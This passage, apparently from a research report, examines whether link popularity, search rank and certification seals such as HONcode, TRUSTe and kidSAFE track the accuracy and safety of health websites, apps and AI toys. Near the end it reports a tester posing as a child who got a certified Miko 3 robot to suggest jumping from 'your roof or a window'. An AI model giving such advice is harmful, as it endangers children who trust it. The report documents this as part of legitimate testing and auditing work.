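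A measure of quality can also confuse accuracy with completeness. McNally, Donohue and colleagues (2012), in *Can Consumers Trust Web-Based Information About Celiac Disease?*, scored the two separately for 98 sites about coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. They counted how many of 70 core items each site covered, and what share of those it got right. On average, the sites were 93% accurate but covered only half the items. Non-profit sites had a higher average PageRank than commercial ones (4.2 against 3.1), but both groups were 94% accurate and covered about 35 items.

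The guideline score for depression sites doesn't separate omissions from errors. A site gets the same zero for saying nothing about suddenly stopping antidepressants as for saying it is safe. Part of the correlation with PageRank may therefore exist because well-linked sites were bigger and covered more. Broader coverage would still help readers, since omissions can be dangerous, but it would not show that popular sites made fewer mistakes.

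Who runs a site may also explain some of the correlation. In Griffiths and Christensen's sample, sites run by organisations averaged 6.1 guideline points and those run by individuals averaged 1.5. Organisations may both attract more links and employ people who know the guidelines, but the sample was too small to separate the effects of different features. McNally and colleagues found that the type of publisher didn't predict the accuracy of information on coeliac disease, so ownership isn't a reliable guide to accuracy either.

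### When the yardstick is itself a kind of popularity

Some surveys counted a site as high quality if an organisation that lists or certifies sites had approved it. This can make the comparison with popularity circular, because such organisations may favour well-known sites, and being listed can make a site better known.

The earliest survey, Hernández-Borges (1999), *Can Examination of WWW Usage Statistics and other Indirect Quality Indicators*, collected 363 sites on child health from eight services that reviewed websites. The number of links to a site correlated at 0.29 with its rating from the largest service, HealthAtoZ. Daily visits correlated at 0.79 with ratings from another service, Medical Matrix, but only about 10% of all the sites had a visit counter, so that figure is based on very few sites. The paper argued that links could be a practical way to rate large numbers of sites,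 because linking to a site resembles citing an article.

That would work only if the reviewers were good judges of quality, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that they were. Only 25 sites had ratings from two or more services, and those ratings showed no significant correlation with each other, though the test was weak with so few sites. The 25 also had more links than the rest, which suggests that reviewers were more likely to notice sites that were already prominent.

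Kitchens, Harle and their co-author used a much larger sample for *Quality of health-related online search results* (2014). They searched Google for more than 2,000 health terms and checked the first page of results. More than half of the sites were of high quality, according to a University of Florida news release (Martinovich, 2014, *Quality of health-related Internet searches varies, study finds*). Results were better for searches about diagnosing and treating physical illness than for searches about prevention or social health. A search for "newborn vaccines", for instance, returned blogs and forums that discussed delaying or refusing recommended vaccinations.

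In this study, "high quality" meant that a site had the HONcode seal or appeared in MedlinePlus, a consumer health website run by the US National Institutes of Health. Nobody scored the advice itself. A MedlinePlus listing is also a link from a prominent site, which would tend to raise a site's PageRank and perhaps its position in Google, so some of the high-quality sites may have been on the first page partly because MedlinePlus listed them. The difference between topics is more informative, although it could also mean that HONcode and MedlinePlus covered some topics less thoroughly.

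*Evaluating breast cancer websites targeting Arabic speakers* (Jasem, AlMeraj and Alhuwail, 2022) scored quality with the checklist behind the Health On the Net Foundation's seal, and only ten sites met its inclusion criteria. With ten sites, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a survey of this size would probably miss a relationship as strong as the one Griffiths and Christensen found.

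### Search position since 2020

Recent surveys mostly use a site's position in the search results, since that is what users see. Position reflects more than popularity. *Google Medical Update* reported that health sites that didn't meet Google's standards had lost visibility since September 2018. Google doesn't publish its ranking method, so the reason is partly guesswork, but its guidelines for judging pages cover the main content, who is responsible for it, and the reputation of the site or author. A modern search position should therefore be a better guide to quality than a link count.

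There is little evidence that search position is a better guide. The clearest positive result comes from *Assessing the quality of online resources for vascular neurosurgery*, a 2026 survey of websites about operations on blood vessels in the brain and at the base of the skull. English-language sites in the first five positions had a median DISCERN score of 49.8, compared with 40 to 42 for those further down the top 20. The difference matters because 71% of the clicks that Eysenbach recorded in Heidelberg went to the first five results. But both groups scored in DISCERN's "fair" band, and the German-language results showed no significant relationship between position and score.

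Other surveys found little or nothing:

- *Quality of consumer-oriented websites containing information about the second trimester ultrasound examination* found that better-placed sites on pregnancy scans did slightly better on DISCERN's reliability questions (−0.28), but not significantly better on completeness or the total DISCERN score. Traffic rank had no significant relationship with any of the measures.
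- *User's Search for Information* compared websites about infections caught in hospital in English, Romanian and Hungarian. Google position had a correlation of −0.17 with accuracy, which could be chance. A score for credibility, based on features such as named authors and references, did better at 0.37.
- *Diving into the Digital Landscape* found no correlation between Google position and either DISCERN or JAMA scores for English and German sites on jaundice in newborn babies.
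- *Online Patient Education Materials on Iron Deficiency Anemia* found that high-quality pages were no more common on Google's first page than on later ones.
- *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* found no significant trend among the top ten results on Google or Yahoo for type 2 diabetes. On Bing, the lower-quality sites tended to rank higher.

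Most of these surveys used DISCERN or the JAMA benchmarks, which measure how well pages are presented more than whether they are right. Several also compared only the first ten or twenty results, and a weak relationship between rank and quality score is to be expected over so narrow a range. *American, British, and Italian Online Information on the Health Risks* (Di Gennaro, Licata and colleagues, 2026) covered 290 pages from the first 100 Google results in three countries for the question "Is eating meat bad for you?", so range restriction is a less convincing explanation for its result. A page's position did not predict whether it met at least three JAMA benchmarks, but its country did, with 78% of British pages meeting that standard, 61% of American pages and 22% of Italian ones. A high position in one country's results is therefore little guide to how a page would compare with those in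 another's. The researchers did not check whether any of the pages contained harmful advice.

### What popularity could separate

The best case for popularity is that it can help screen out very poor sites when somebody is choosing from the whole field. Griffiths and Christensen suggested using PageRank this way, before a more careful review. But if the relationship in their data was a straight line, each extra level of PageRank went with only about one more correct guideline statement. A site at level 7, the highest in the sample, would get about seven of the 20 statements right on average, so even the most popular site on a subject could leave out most of what a patient needs to know.

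Popularity was much less useful for comparing prominent sites, and it could be misleading about new or little-known ones. None of these surveys tested whether popular sites gave advice that was less likely to harm people. The guideline score comes closest to measuring this, but it is a count that gives safety warnings no extra weight.

Links also tracked the quality of a site's content better than visits did. People who run websites create links, and on a medical topic some of them are doctors, librarians or patient groups who can tell good information from bad, whereas anyone can add to a site's traffic. The two measures overlap only partly. The correlation between links and daily visits was 0.46 in the 1999 survey of child health sites, and PageRank was only weakly related to Iranian traffic rank in the Persian survey. Traffic was at best a weak guide to content quality in the Persian and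 pregnancy surveys. An assistant's conversation count is much more like traffic than links, so the moderate correlations from 2005 probably overstate how useful that count is to a user.

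## Surveys of certified health pages: did the HONcode seal mark accuracy?

A seal ought to be a better guide to a health site's accuracy than a link count, because a certifier examines the site first, while a person who links to it may only have glanced at it. The best test case is the HONcode seal, which the Health On the Net Foundation (HON), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, gave to health websites from 1996 until 2022. Certified sites were usually more open about who wrote them and where their information came from, but the evidence that they were more accurate is much weaker.

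### What HON checked

*Evolution of health web certification through the HONcode experience* (Boyer, Baujard and Geissbuhler, 2011), written by people at the foundation, summarises the code's eight principles. Half of these principles overlap with the JAMA benchmarks.

| HONcode principle | What the site had to do | Overlapping JAMA benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | State the authors' qualifications | Authorship |
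| Complementarity | Support the relationship between patient and doctor, not replace it | None |
| Privacy | Protect visitors' personal data | None |
| Attribution | Cite its sources and date its pages | Attribution and currency |
| Justifiability | Back up claims about benefits and performance | None |
| Transparency | Present information accessibly and give a working email contact | None |
| Financial disclosure | Name its sources of funding | Disclosure |
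| Advertising policy | Keep advertising distinct from editorial content | Disclosure |

Certification was voluntary. A site's owner applied on HON's website, where a preliminary check showed which principles the site didn't yet meet. HON's reviewers then examined the site and told the owner what to add. After the owner made the changes, HON issued a seal for one year and reviewed the site annually. Visitors could report a certified site that broke the code, and HON dealt with complaints within two weeks. A site that no longer complied got a warning and could lose its seal.

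HONcode certification served more to improve sites than to screen them, since most owners willing to make the required changes could presumably pass. Boyer and colleagues describe its aim as bringing sites up to a certain level of transparency. France chose HON as the official certifier of French health websites in 2007, and by the end of 2010 HON had certified more than 7,400 sites in 102 countries.

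The procedure did not require reviewers to compare a site's advice with clinical guidelines, and HON was open about this. *Review Of Internet Health Information Quality Initiatives* (Risk and Dzenowagis, 2001) quotes its statement that the code was not an award system and did not intend to rate the quality of a site's information. *Orthopaedic Patient Information on the World Wide Web* (Cassidy and Baker, 2017) quotes a later statement that HON "cannot guarantee the accuracy of medical information" on a site, or its completeness. The justifiability principle came closest to a check on content, but a site owner can cite a source for a bad recommendation. A page about sore calves could name its doctor, date its text, and list its references and funders without mentioning blood clots as a possible cause.

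The seal was good evidence that a site met the eight principles it certified. In 2008, HON and the French National Authority for Health checked French sites six to eight months after certification and found that 89% still met all eight, compared with 0.6% of French health sites that had never applied. HON's own staff reported these figures, but the gap is too large for a modest bias to explain. A site failed if it lacked any one item, such as an advertising policy, so the 0.6% doesn't mean that nearly all other health sites were bad.

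### Why certified sites scored higher on quality

Several surveys found that certified sites scored higher on standard quality measures. The most favourable, *Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019), compared 37 sites from the top results of Google, Bing and Yahoo. The 16 certified sites scored significantly higher on both DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks, and the researchers recommended that health professionals direct patients to certified sites.

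Commercial publishers were much more likely to have the seal. Twelve of the 15 sites run by for-profit organisations had it, compared with three of the 14 run by governments and other non-profits and none of the four run by professional societies. This fits the idea that publishers with the most to gain from a seal are the most eager to apply. The for-profit and non-profit sites had almost the same average DISCERN score (42.5 and 43.9), so a patient who avoided every site without a seal would have missed most of the non-profit sites for no good reason.

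The seal didn't even guarantee full disclosure. Nine of the 37 sites met the JAMA benchmark for disclosure, so at least seven of the 16 certified sites failed it. The JAMA benchmark requires somewhat more than HON did, and the researchers may have missed a disclosure elsewhere on a site. Some certified sites may also have stopped complying since their last review.

Certified sites had no clear advantage on clinical content in surveys that scored it separately. *The Value of Web-Based Patient Education Materials on Transarterial Chemoembolization* (Sideris, Vyllioti and colleagues, 2021) assessed information on a liver cancer treatment that delivers drugs through an artery and cuts off the tumour's blood supply. Nine of the 78 website domains had the seal. These nine scored higher on the JAMA benchmarks, but not significantly higher on DISCERN or on a checklist of 35 points that patients should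 know. With so few certified domains, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

*Quality of Web-Based Sickle Cell Disease Resources for Health Care Transition* (Annesi, Steinway and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 certified and 52 uncertified sites for young people with sickle cell disease moving from child to adult care. The certified sites were about two school grades easier to read and scored higher on EQIP, a 20-question tool for judging patient information (58 against 48 out of 100). But on a 12-item checklist of what these patients need to know, the certified sites averaged 21 out of 100 and the others 28. That difference could easily be chance, although it appears in the abstract as a finding. The difference in EQIP scores wasn't significant in a sample the same group collected in 2018.

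The strongest correlation between a seal and a quality score comes from *A Cross‐Sectional Study of the Quality of Online Information on Periodontal Surgery* (Mak, Kaur and Meade, 2025), a survey of 55 sites about gum surgery. Fourteen had either the HONcode seal or @TRUST, a similar badge from another organisation. All 14 met all four JAMA benchmarks, while 30 of the other 41 met only one. The correlation between having a seal and the JAMA score was 0.83.

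Such a high correlation is unsurprising because the two measures overlap. Before HON issued a seal, it required the site's owner to state the authors' qualifications, cite sources, date pages and name funders. Pages then earn points on the JAMA benchmarks for almost the same things.

DISCERN overlaps with the code less, since nearly half of its questions are about the treatments. A seal for disclosure should therefore predict the JAMA score well, DISCERN less well and clinical content hardly at all, and the chemoembolization and sickle cell surveys roughly show this. The osteoarthritis survey fits this pattern less well, because its certified sites did clearly better on DISCERN. Publishers that apply for a seal may also have editors who write fuller pages. In the gum surgery survey, for example, every certified site was a healthcare portal, a category that included WebMD and the Mayo Clinic,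 so it is impossible to separate the effect of the seal from that of an editorial department. Even the portals averaged only 2.4 out of 5 for explaining what would happen without treatment.

Some surveys found too few certified pages to support a firm conclusion. Josey, Gaid and colleagues (2023), in *The Quality, Readability, and Accuracy of the Information on Google About Cannabis*, found the seal on four of 82 pages about cannabis and driving, and no significant difference in quality between pages with and without it. *The Readability and Quality of Web-Based Patient Information on Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* (2023) found the seal on one site, which scored below the average on DISCERN and missed one JAMA benchmark.

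### The few tests against accuracy

The best evidence for the seal comes from the oldest study, *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet* (Fallis and Frické, 2002). It scored 100 pages about treating a child's fever at home against authoritative medical sources and recorded which of the commonly recommended signs of quality each page had. Pages with the HONcode logo, an organisation's domain name or a copyright notice tended to be more accurate. Accuracy was not associated with naming the author or with the author having medical credentials. Pages with advertising or without up-to-date dates were not found to be less accurate.

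Oddly, the HONcode logo was associated with accuracy, but authors' credentials, which the code's first principle concerns, were not. One explanation is that the logo was a sign of a conscientious owner. In the early years, an owner had to have heard of the code, read it and bothered to comply. Risk and Dzenowagis described it in 2001 as a self-certification system in which HON had little control over how sites used the logo. Similarly, a copyright notice doesn't improve the advice on a page, but careful owners may be more likely to add one. If this explains the association, the logo would become a less useful sign of accuracy as more owners adopted it for marketing.

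Chance is another possibility, since a researcher who tests many signs will usually find a few that seem to work. When Frické and colleagues repeated the exercise for carpal tunnel syndrome, they found three different signs of accuracy, two of them measures of popularity.

Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, tested some of the disclosures that HON required, though not the seal. They checked whether 121 sites on five topics, including ankle sprains and emergency contraception, gave a clear source, a date, and an indication of how strong the evidence was for each piece of information. They measured accuracy as the share of guideline statements that a site included. All three features correlated only slightly or at best moderately with accuracy.

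Naming a source was a weak guide to a site's quality because nearly all the sites (113, or 93%) did so, yet only 28 covered more than two-thirds of the guideline statements. At least 85 of the sites that named a source therefore left out a third or more of those statements.

The largest comparison is Nădăşan, Gasparik and Măruşteri (2023), in *Is “Health on The Net” Certification a Reliable Indicator of Quality?*, which combined 21 earlier studies with 1,040 English and Romanian pages. These studies scored completeness and accuracy separately, as McNally and colleagues did for coeliac disease. The results for the two languages were the reverse of each other:

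| Pages | Share with the seal | Link with completeness | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.6% | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.886 |
| Romanian | 1.1% | p = 0.201 | p = 0.018 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the seal made no difference. Among the English pages, the link with completeness was almost certainly real, but there was no sign of a link with accuracy. The encouraging Romanian result for accuracy rests on very few pages. Even if nearly all of the 1,040 pages had been Romanian, 1.1% would be only 11 pages, and the true number was probably about half that. Two or three unusually good pages could produce such a result.

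Nădăşan and colleagues published this as a conference abstract, which gives p-values but not the sizes of the differences. With hundreds of pages, even a small difference in completeness can produce a very low p-value, so certified English pages may have covered only slightly more than uncertified ones. The same large portals may also have appeared in several of the 21 studies.

The English result is plausible because prominent pages seem to differ more in what they leave out than in what they get wrong. The coeliac disease sites showed this pattern, and Josey and colleagues found something similar for cannabis and driving. Of the pages that discussed how cannabis affects driving ability, 92% were accurate about it. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, on how police detect impaired drivers. When most pages are accurate about what they cover, certified pages have less room to be more accurate than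 the rest. The extra items on certified pages would still matter for safety if they were warnings.

Only one of these surveys listed dangerous advice separately. In *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web*, Zun, Downey and Brown started with the 15 busiest health sites in February 2008 and kept the 12 that covered the topics they wanted. They scored each site on 123 points about heart attacks, strokes, flu and fever in children. They also gave each site up to five points for credentials, including one for a review by HON or by URAC, a US accreditation body. The correlation between credentials and completeness was −0.385, so sites with better credentials tended to be less complete, though with only 12 sites that could be chance.

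Zun and colleagues had found six inaccurate or dangerous pieces of advice in a similar survey in 2002, including an article that recommended bathing in cool water and taking supplements straight after a stroke. In 2008 they found none. They suggested that removing such advice might be the main purpose of reviews by organisations like HON. But HON's procedure didn't include looking for dangerous advice, and only four of the sites appeared in both surveys. The 2008 survey also can't show whether certified sites are less likely to give dangerous advice, because none of the sites gave any.

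### Whether users noticed

Some of the people Eysenbach and Köhler interviewed in Heidelberg said that a controlling authority or third-party endorsement would help, though nobody had clicked the HON logo in the laboratory searches. One wanted the German health ministry or another authority to check the content and confirm that it was "OK". HON didn't offer that kind of check on whether the advice was right.

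Disclosure did little for these users. Whenever participants couldn't say afterwards who was behind an answer, the site had given that information. Six searches for the law on abortion ended on Austrian or Swiss sites, where the law described didn't necessarily apply in Germany, and the participant realised the site was foreign in only three of them. HON's principles help only readers who check who wrote a page and when.

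People who did notice the logo may have misunderstood it. *The Readability and Quality of Web-Based Patient Information on Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* notes Eysenbach's concern that the public might mistake it for an award. Cassidy and Baker point out that HON reviewed sites and demanded that they remove the seal if their standards fell, but disclaimed responsibility for the sites' content. Critics thought this would confuse people.

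Fake seals were another problem. HON kept the seal's image on its own server so it could update or withdraw the seal when a site's status changed. But a site could still copy the image, and a visitor had to click the seal to find out whether it was valid. If the Heidelberg participants were typical, few visitors would have done so. HON threatened legal action against misuse but relied partly on visitors to report it.

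### How the seal ended

HON announced on its website that it would close permanently on December 15, 2022. Cherian (2023), in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*, reported the notice to an international health information forum the following March. The notice gave no reason except that it was "no longer possible to maintain it". In the same discussion, Al-Shorbaji, a retired World Health Organization (WHO) director, wrote that Célia Boyer of HON had told him more than a year earlier that it might close for lack of funding. The forum's moderator, a long-standing supporter, thought that only a tiny minority of health website users had ever known about the code.

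Al-Shorbaji's account is second-hand, but it fits HON's history. According to California Healthline's *Health on the Net Foundation Loses Financial Backer*, HON's main funder, the Geneva health ministry, decided to withdraw when about 3,000 sites had the seal. HON considered charging for accreditation but worried that this could "introduce bias". From August 2014 it did charge for renewals, at a rate that depended on a site's type and popularity. Its income then depended partly on the sites it approved, which gave it the incentive Edelman warned about. It is unclear whether HON became more lenient. The fee may have deterred some site owners. In the sickle cell surveys, the share of certified sites fell from 28% in 2018 to 22% in 2021, but a drop that small could be due to chance.

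Other schemes had similar trouble. Among the 13 that Risk and Dzenowagis reviewed in 2001 were a British set of standards whose association was already inactive and an American scoring tool from 1997–98 that nobody was maintaining. URAC was more demanding. Its staff visited applicants in person, and it required each to have a committee overseeing the ethics of its online work. It charged $2,000 to $5,000 plus travel, which a hospital group could afford more easily than a patient charity. HON's cheaper check reached thousands of sites, but HON had to find other money to pay for the reviews.

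WHO tried to avoid seals by reserving part of the web for trusted health information. *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued' (8) The role of WHO* (Ana, 2023) responds to an account by Chris Zielinski of the University of Winchester, who wrote that WHO had twice applied to run the .health domain for this purpose, the second time under Al-Shorbaji. ICANN, the body that oversees internet domain names, rejected both applications, and .health is now a commercial domain.

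A trusted domain would have had one clear advantage over a seal, because users could see the address without clicking anything. It would still have certified the publisher rather than each page. Zielinski argued that provenance is the only available guarantee of quality, because a good source is likely to publish the best information. Ana replied that provenance alone shouldn't be enough and urged WHO to keep trying. Another participant, Thomas Krichel, asked who would own and run such a scheme, and whether it might hold back science, which depends on people challenging accepted information.

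The badges and the criteria stayed in use after the foundation closed. Mak and colleagues searched for gum surgery in October 2023, more than nine months after HON's closing date, and still counted HONcode and @TRUST seals together as certification. If any of the 14 seals were HONcode seals, nobody was reviewing them any more.

Researchers still use the eight HONcode principles to judge websites and chatbots, as Bayani, Ayotte and Nikiema note in *Automated Credibility Assessment of Web-Based Health Information*. They trained software to check the principles automatically on 538 pages, which meant turning each principle into something a program could find in the text. The program looked for a name and a degree to check authority, and for a sentence such as a suggestion to consult a doctor to check complementarity. A separate fact-checking step covered whether the health content agreed with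 current science. A chatbot can suggest seeing a doctor in a wrong answer, so passing the complementarity check doesn't show that the answer is accurate.

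## Audits of certified websites and apps

The surveys of certified health pages mostly scored text, which an owner can improve once a certifier explains what is missing. An audit is a stricter test because the auditor uses the certified product and records what it does. Outsiders have audited certified websites, phone apps and, most recently, AI toys. They mostly looked for spam, harmful software and careless handling of personal data, so their results are only indirect evidence about the safety of advice. Because these faults are easy to verify, though, audits can show where a certifier went wrong.

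### TRUSTe and a stricter rival

TRUSTe began offering its privacy seal to websites in 1997. A site had to publish a privacy policy, certify its own practices, accept a complaints process and pay up to $7,999 a year. The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a US network of local organisations that handle complaints about businesses, ran a rival privacy seal called BBBOnLine. It cost up to $7,000 and was harder to get. An applicant had to belong to a local BBB chapter, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen privacy rules.

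Edelman tested both seals with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address into every sign-up form it found, so it could trace any spam to the site that had collected the address. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites among about 530,000 of the most visited:

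| Group | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests | Passed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 50 | 874 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 515,309 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 284 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 13,196 | 515,898 | 2.5% |

The odds of a site being untrustworthy (untrustworthy sites divided by trustworthy ones) were 50/874 = 0.057 for sites with the TRUSTe seal and 13,148/515,309 = 0.026 for the rest, an odds ratio of about 2.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The seal was also more common among untrustworthy sites than trustworthy ones (0.38% against 0.17%), so by Bayes' rule, seeing it raises the probability that a site is untrustworthy.

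Most sites with the seal were still fine, and the seal did not necessarily make any site worse. TRUSTe's members tended to run complex commercial sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test than simple static sites. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. With the same adjustments for traffic and type of site, the estimated effect shrank by about a third but remained statistically significant.

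The seal also became a less reliable sign of trustworthiness over time, as Edelman's theory of slow-learning users predicted. TRUSTe's founding members were trustworthy companies that preferred a private seal to government regulation, and none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy. Untrustworthy sites made up 1.7% of the 1,527 certified in August 2000 and 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. These figures assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it, because Edelman had no earlier test results.

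### How TRUSTe enforced its rules

TRUSTe had a small staff and relied heavily on users' complaints and on what sites reported about themselves. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. None led to a revocation or an on-site audit. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own privacy policy.

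The rules were also narrow and did not limit how many emails a site could send or what its software could do. MaxMoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, generated 485 emails a week to a single test address. Another certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known for installing itself without consent. Visitors who saw the seal would probably not have guessed that the rules didn't cover such behaviour.

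TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation programme would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". Erring that way may be fair to businesses, but wrongly approving a bad site is the worse mistake for someone deciding whether to hand over an email address.

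TRUSTe added that MaxMoolah and Direct Revenue had since left the programme. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that MaxMoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that both had behaved badly all along. Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe in a comment under its post, acknowledged that some companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out. She said TRUSTe's job was to get companies to change, which is similar to how HON saw its own role.

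Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason for caution because his study assumes SiteAdvisor's ratings are correct. But he applied the same ratings to sites with and without the seal, and he cites an earlier study that didn't depend on them. In that study, LaRose and Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection.

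BBBOnLine looked better, but the evidence is weak. Three of its 287 members failed, while about seven would have failed at the rate of other sites, and that difference could be chance. Edelman writes that the result held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, but his table shows a negative estimate for those sites. That may be a misprint, and the estimate isn't statistically significant either way.

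### Annual reviews that didn't take place

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later investigated TRUSTe. Its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified every member annually but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe's seals linked to a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed who held the seal and when it expired. A visitor who clicked the seal could therefore have seen it confirmed as valid for a site that TRUSTe hadn't reviewed that year.

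The FTC also objected to how TRUSTe described itself. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but went on recertifying clients whose privacy policies still called it an independent non-profit. Some of those policies didn't change until autumn 2013.

TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). It said it regretted falling short of its own standards (Fox Business, *FTC says firm that offered online privacy certificates didn't check compliance*). The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to keep detailed records of its work on children's privacy for ten years. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, probably less than a proper review would have cost.

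TRUSTe also ran a programme for children's websites. It was one of the private "safe harbor" programmes that the FTC can approve under US children's privacy law, and a company can show that it complies with the law by joining one. In April 2017, New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of its 32 customers for tracking software (Hunton, 2017). The investigation began with the toy maker Hasbro and the games company Roblox. Both had used TRUSTe's programme and had third-party trackers on their sites, according to IAPP's *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*. TRUSTe paid another $100,000.

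### The NHS Health Apps Library

England's National Health Service (NHS) launched its Health Apps Library in March 2013 as a list of apps that doctors could recommend and patients could trust. Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps*, tested 79 of the 88 apps listed that July. Over six months, they used each app with invented personal details and routed its traffic through their own equipment to read everything it sent, including encrypted data. They then compared this data with the app's privacy policy.

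Of the 79 apps, 35 sent identifying information, such as an email address or login details, and 23 of those (66%) sent it without encryption. Four apps sent health information together with the user's identity, also unencrypted. No app encrypted the personal information it stored on the phone, and two had flaws in their online services that let the researchers access user information without authorisation.

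The library had appraised these apps, but it relied largely on what developers declared about privacy. It asked them which data their app transmitted and for proof that they had registered with the UK's data protection regulator. Registering commits a developer to follow the law but doesn't show that the app encrypts passwords. The researchers noted that most of the problems were well known and took little technical knowledge to find.

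The study had no uncertified apps for comparison, so unlike Edelman's study of websites, it can't show whether the library's apps were better or worse than others. Two of the researchers had developed one of the apps, and they left its assessment to a colleague and an outsider.

The study tested the apps' privacy but not the quality of their advice. This omission matters because 46 of the 79 apps offered health information, four gave advice based on symptoms, and four calculated a person's risk of disease. The privacy results don't show whether the advice was good, since an app can give good advice and protect data poorly, or the reverse.

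The researchers told the library about the flaws in November 2014 and published the study in September 2015. NHS England told the BBC (*NHS-approved apps found 'leaking' ID data*) that it had removed some apps, insisted that developers update others, and begun piloting a more thorough way of endorsing apps. NHS England closed the library in October.

*There's an app for that?*, by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, describes the library's closure. The group also had complaints about several apps, some of them about content. Doctoralia, for example, listed family doctors incorrectly, including at least one who had died. NHS England withdrew a handful of apps without announcement, and one of them, My Sex Doctor, was still advertised as NHS-endorsed in commercial app stores when the library closed. medConfidential was a hostile source, but its point about notice is important.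 Someone who had installed an app because the NHS approved it had no obvious way of learning that the approval had been withdrawn.

### Happtique's two weeks

Happtique, a company owned by a New York hospital association, tried to check developers' claims. On December 2, 2013, it announced that it had certified 19 health apps. It reported that the testing company Intertek had checked each app's privacy, security and whether it worked, and that independent clinical experts had checked the content (Happtique, 2013). The fee was reportedly $2,500 to $3,000 for two years (Telehealth and Telecare Aware, *Happtique halts app certification on data security concerns*, 2013).

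Harold Smith, who ran a small health software company, picked two of the certified apps and tested them. Both stored sensitive information such as passwords in plain text and failed to protect health information properly in transit. He told the two developers and Happtique, waited some days for a satisfactory answer, and then published the results on his blog.

Happtique suspended its app certification programme less than two weeks after announcing the first certificates. The company said it was "not satisfied that current testing methodologies appropriately evaluate our standards" (MedCity News, *Happtique suspends mhealth app certification program after software developer exposes security shortcomings*). One of the two developers, the maker of a diabetes tracker, fixed its app straight away.

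Dolan's *Happtique suspends mobile health app certification program* reports that Smith chose the two apps at random. If only five of the 19 apps had been faulty, he would have had about a 6% chance of picking two faulty ones, so the problem was probably widespread, even though the sample was tiny. Dolan also reports that the parent company had cut back its plans for Happtique earlier that year, that most of its managers had left, and that only ten companies had taken part.

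Smith tested only data security, so Happtique's clinical reviewers may still have done their job well. Their half of the scheme was more relevant to advice, which none of the audits of TRUSTe, the NHS library or Happtique examined.

### Badges on AI products

The kidSAFE seal programme, another FTC-approved safe harbor under the children's privacy law, certifies some AI toys. Miko (2025), which makes talking robots for children, announced in December that the kidSAFE+ COPPA seal on two of its robots confirmed they were "safe and privacy-compliant". The standards it described mostly concerned privacy, such as getting a parent's consent before collecting a child's data, but also included other safety and security procedures. It did not mention any test of what the robots tell children.

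In February 2026, staff working for two US senators recorded the network traffic of one of these robots, the Miko 3. They found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio replies to children since December, at least thousands of them. The senators' letter to Miko asked what testing kidSAFE had done before certifying the robots (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). Miko then took the data down, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data* (Senator Blumenthal's office).

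TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* reported that Miko denied customer data had been publicly accessible. Miko's disagreement with Blumenthal's office may be partly about whether a toy's replies count as customer data. The office said the replies often included names and details of conversations. In May 2026, kidSAFE's *Miko 3 and Miko Mini Robots* still listed both robots as members.

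In another test of the Miko 3, a tester for Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, posed as a child and asked for a good place to jump from. The toy suggested "Your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). A robot could meet every requirement on parental consent and still give that advice. But a parent who reads that a certifier has confirmed the toy is safe will probably assume that somebody checked for such answers.

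Both tests covered the same certified product, and neither shows whether toys with the seal are worse than toys without it. Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney thought the safeguards on AI toys were better than those on chatbots for adults, but still insufficient.

Giella (2026) reports that Amazon has since removed a number of AI toys, including Miko's, after more than 150 organisations and experts called on it to act. Brands must now get Amazon's approval before selling AI toys there and meet extra safety and privacy requirements (*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Fairplay, the advocacy group that reported the removals, said a few AI toys had slipped through and that it was unclear how the approval would work.

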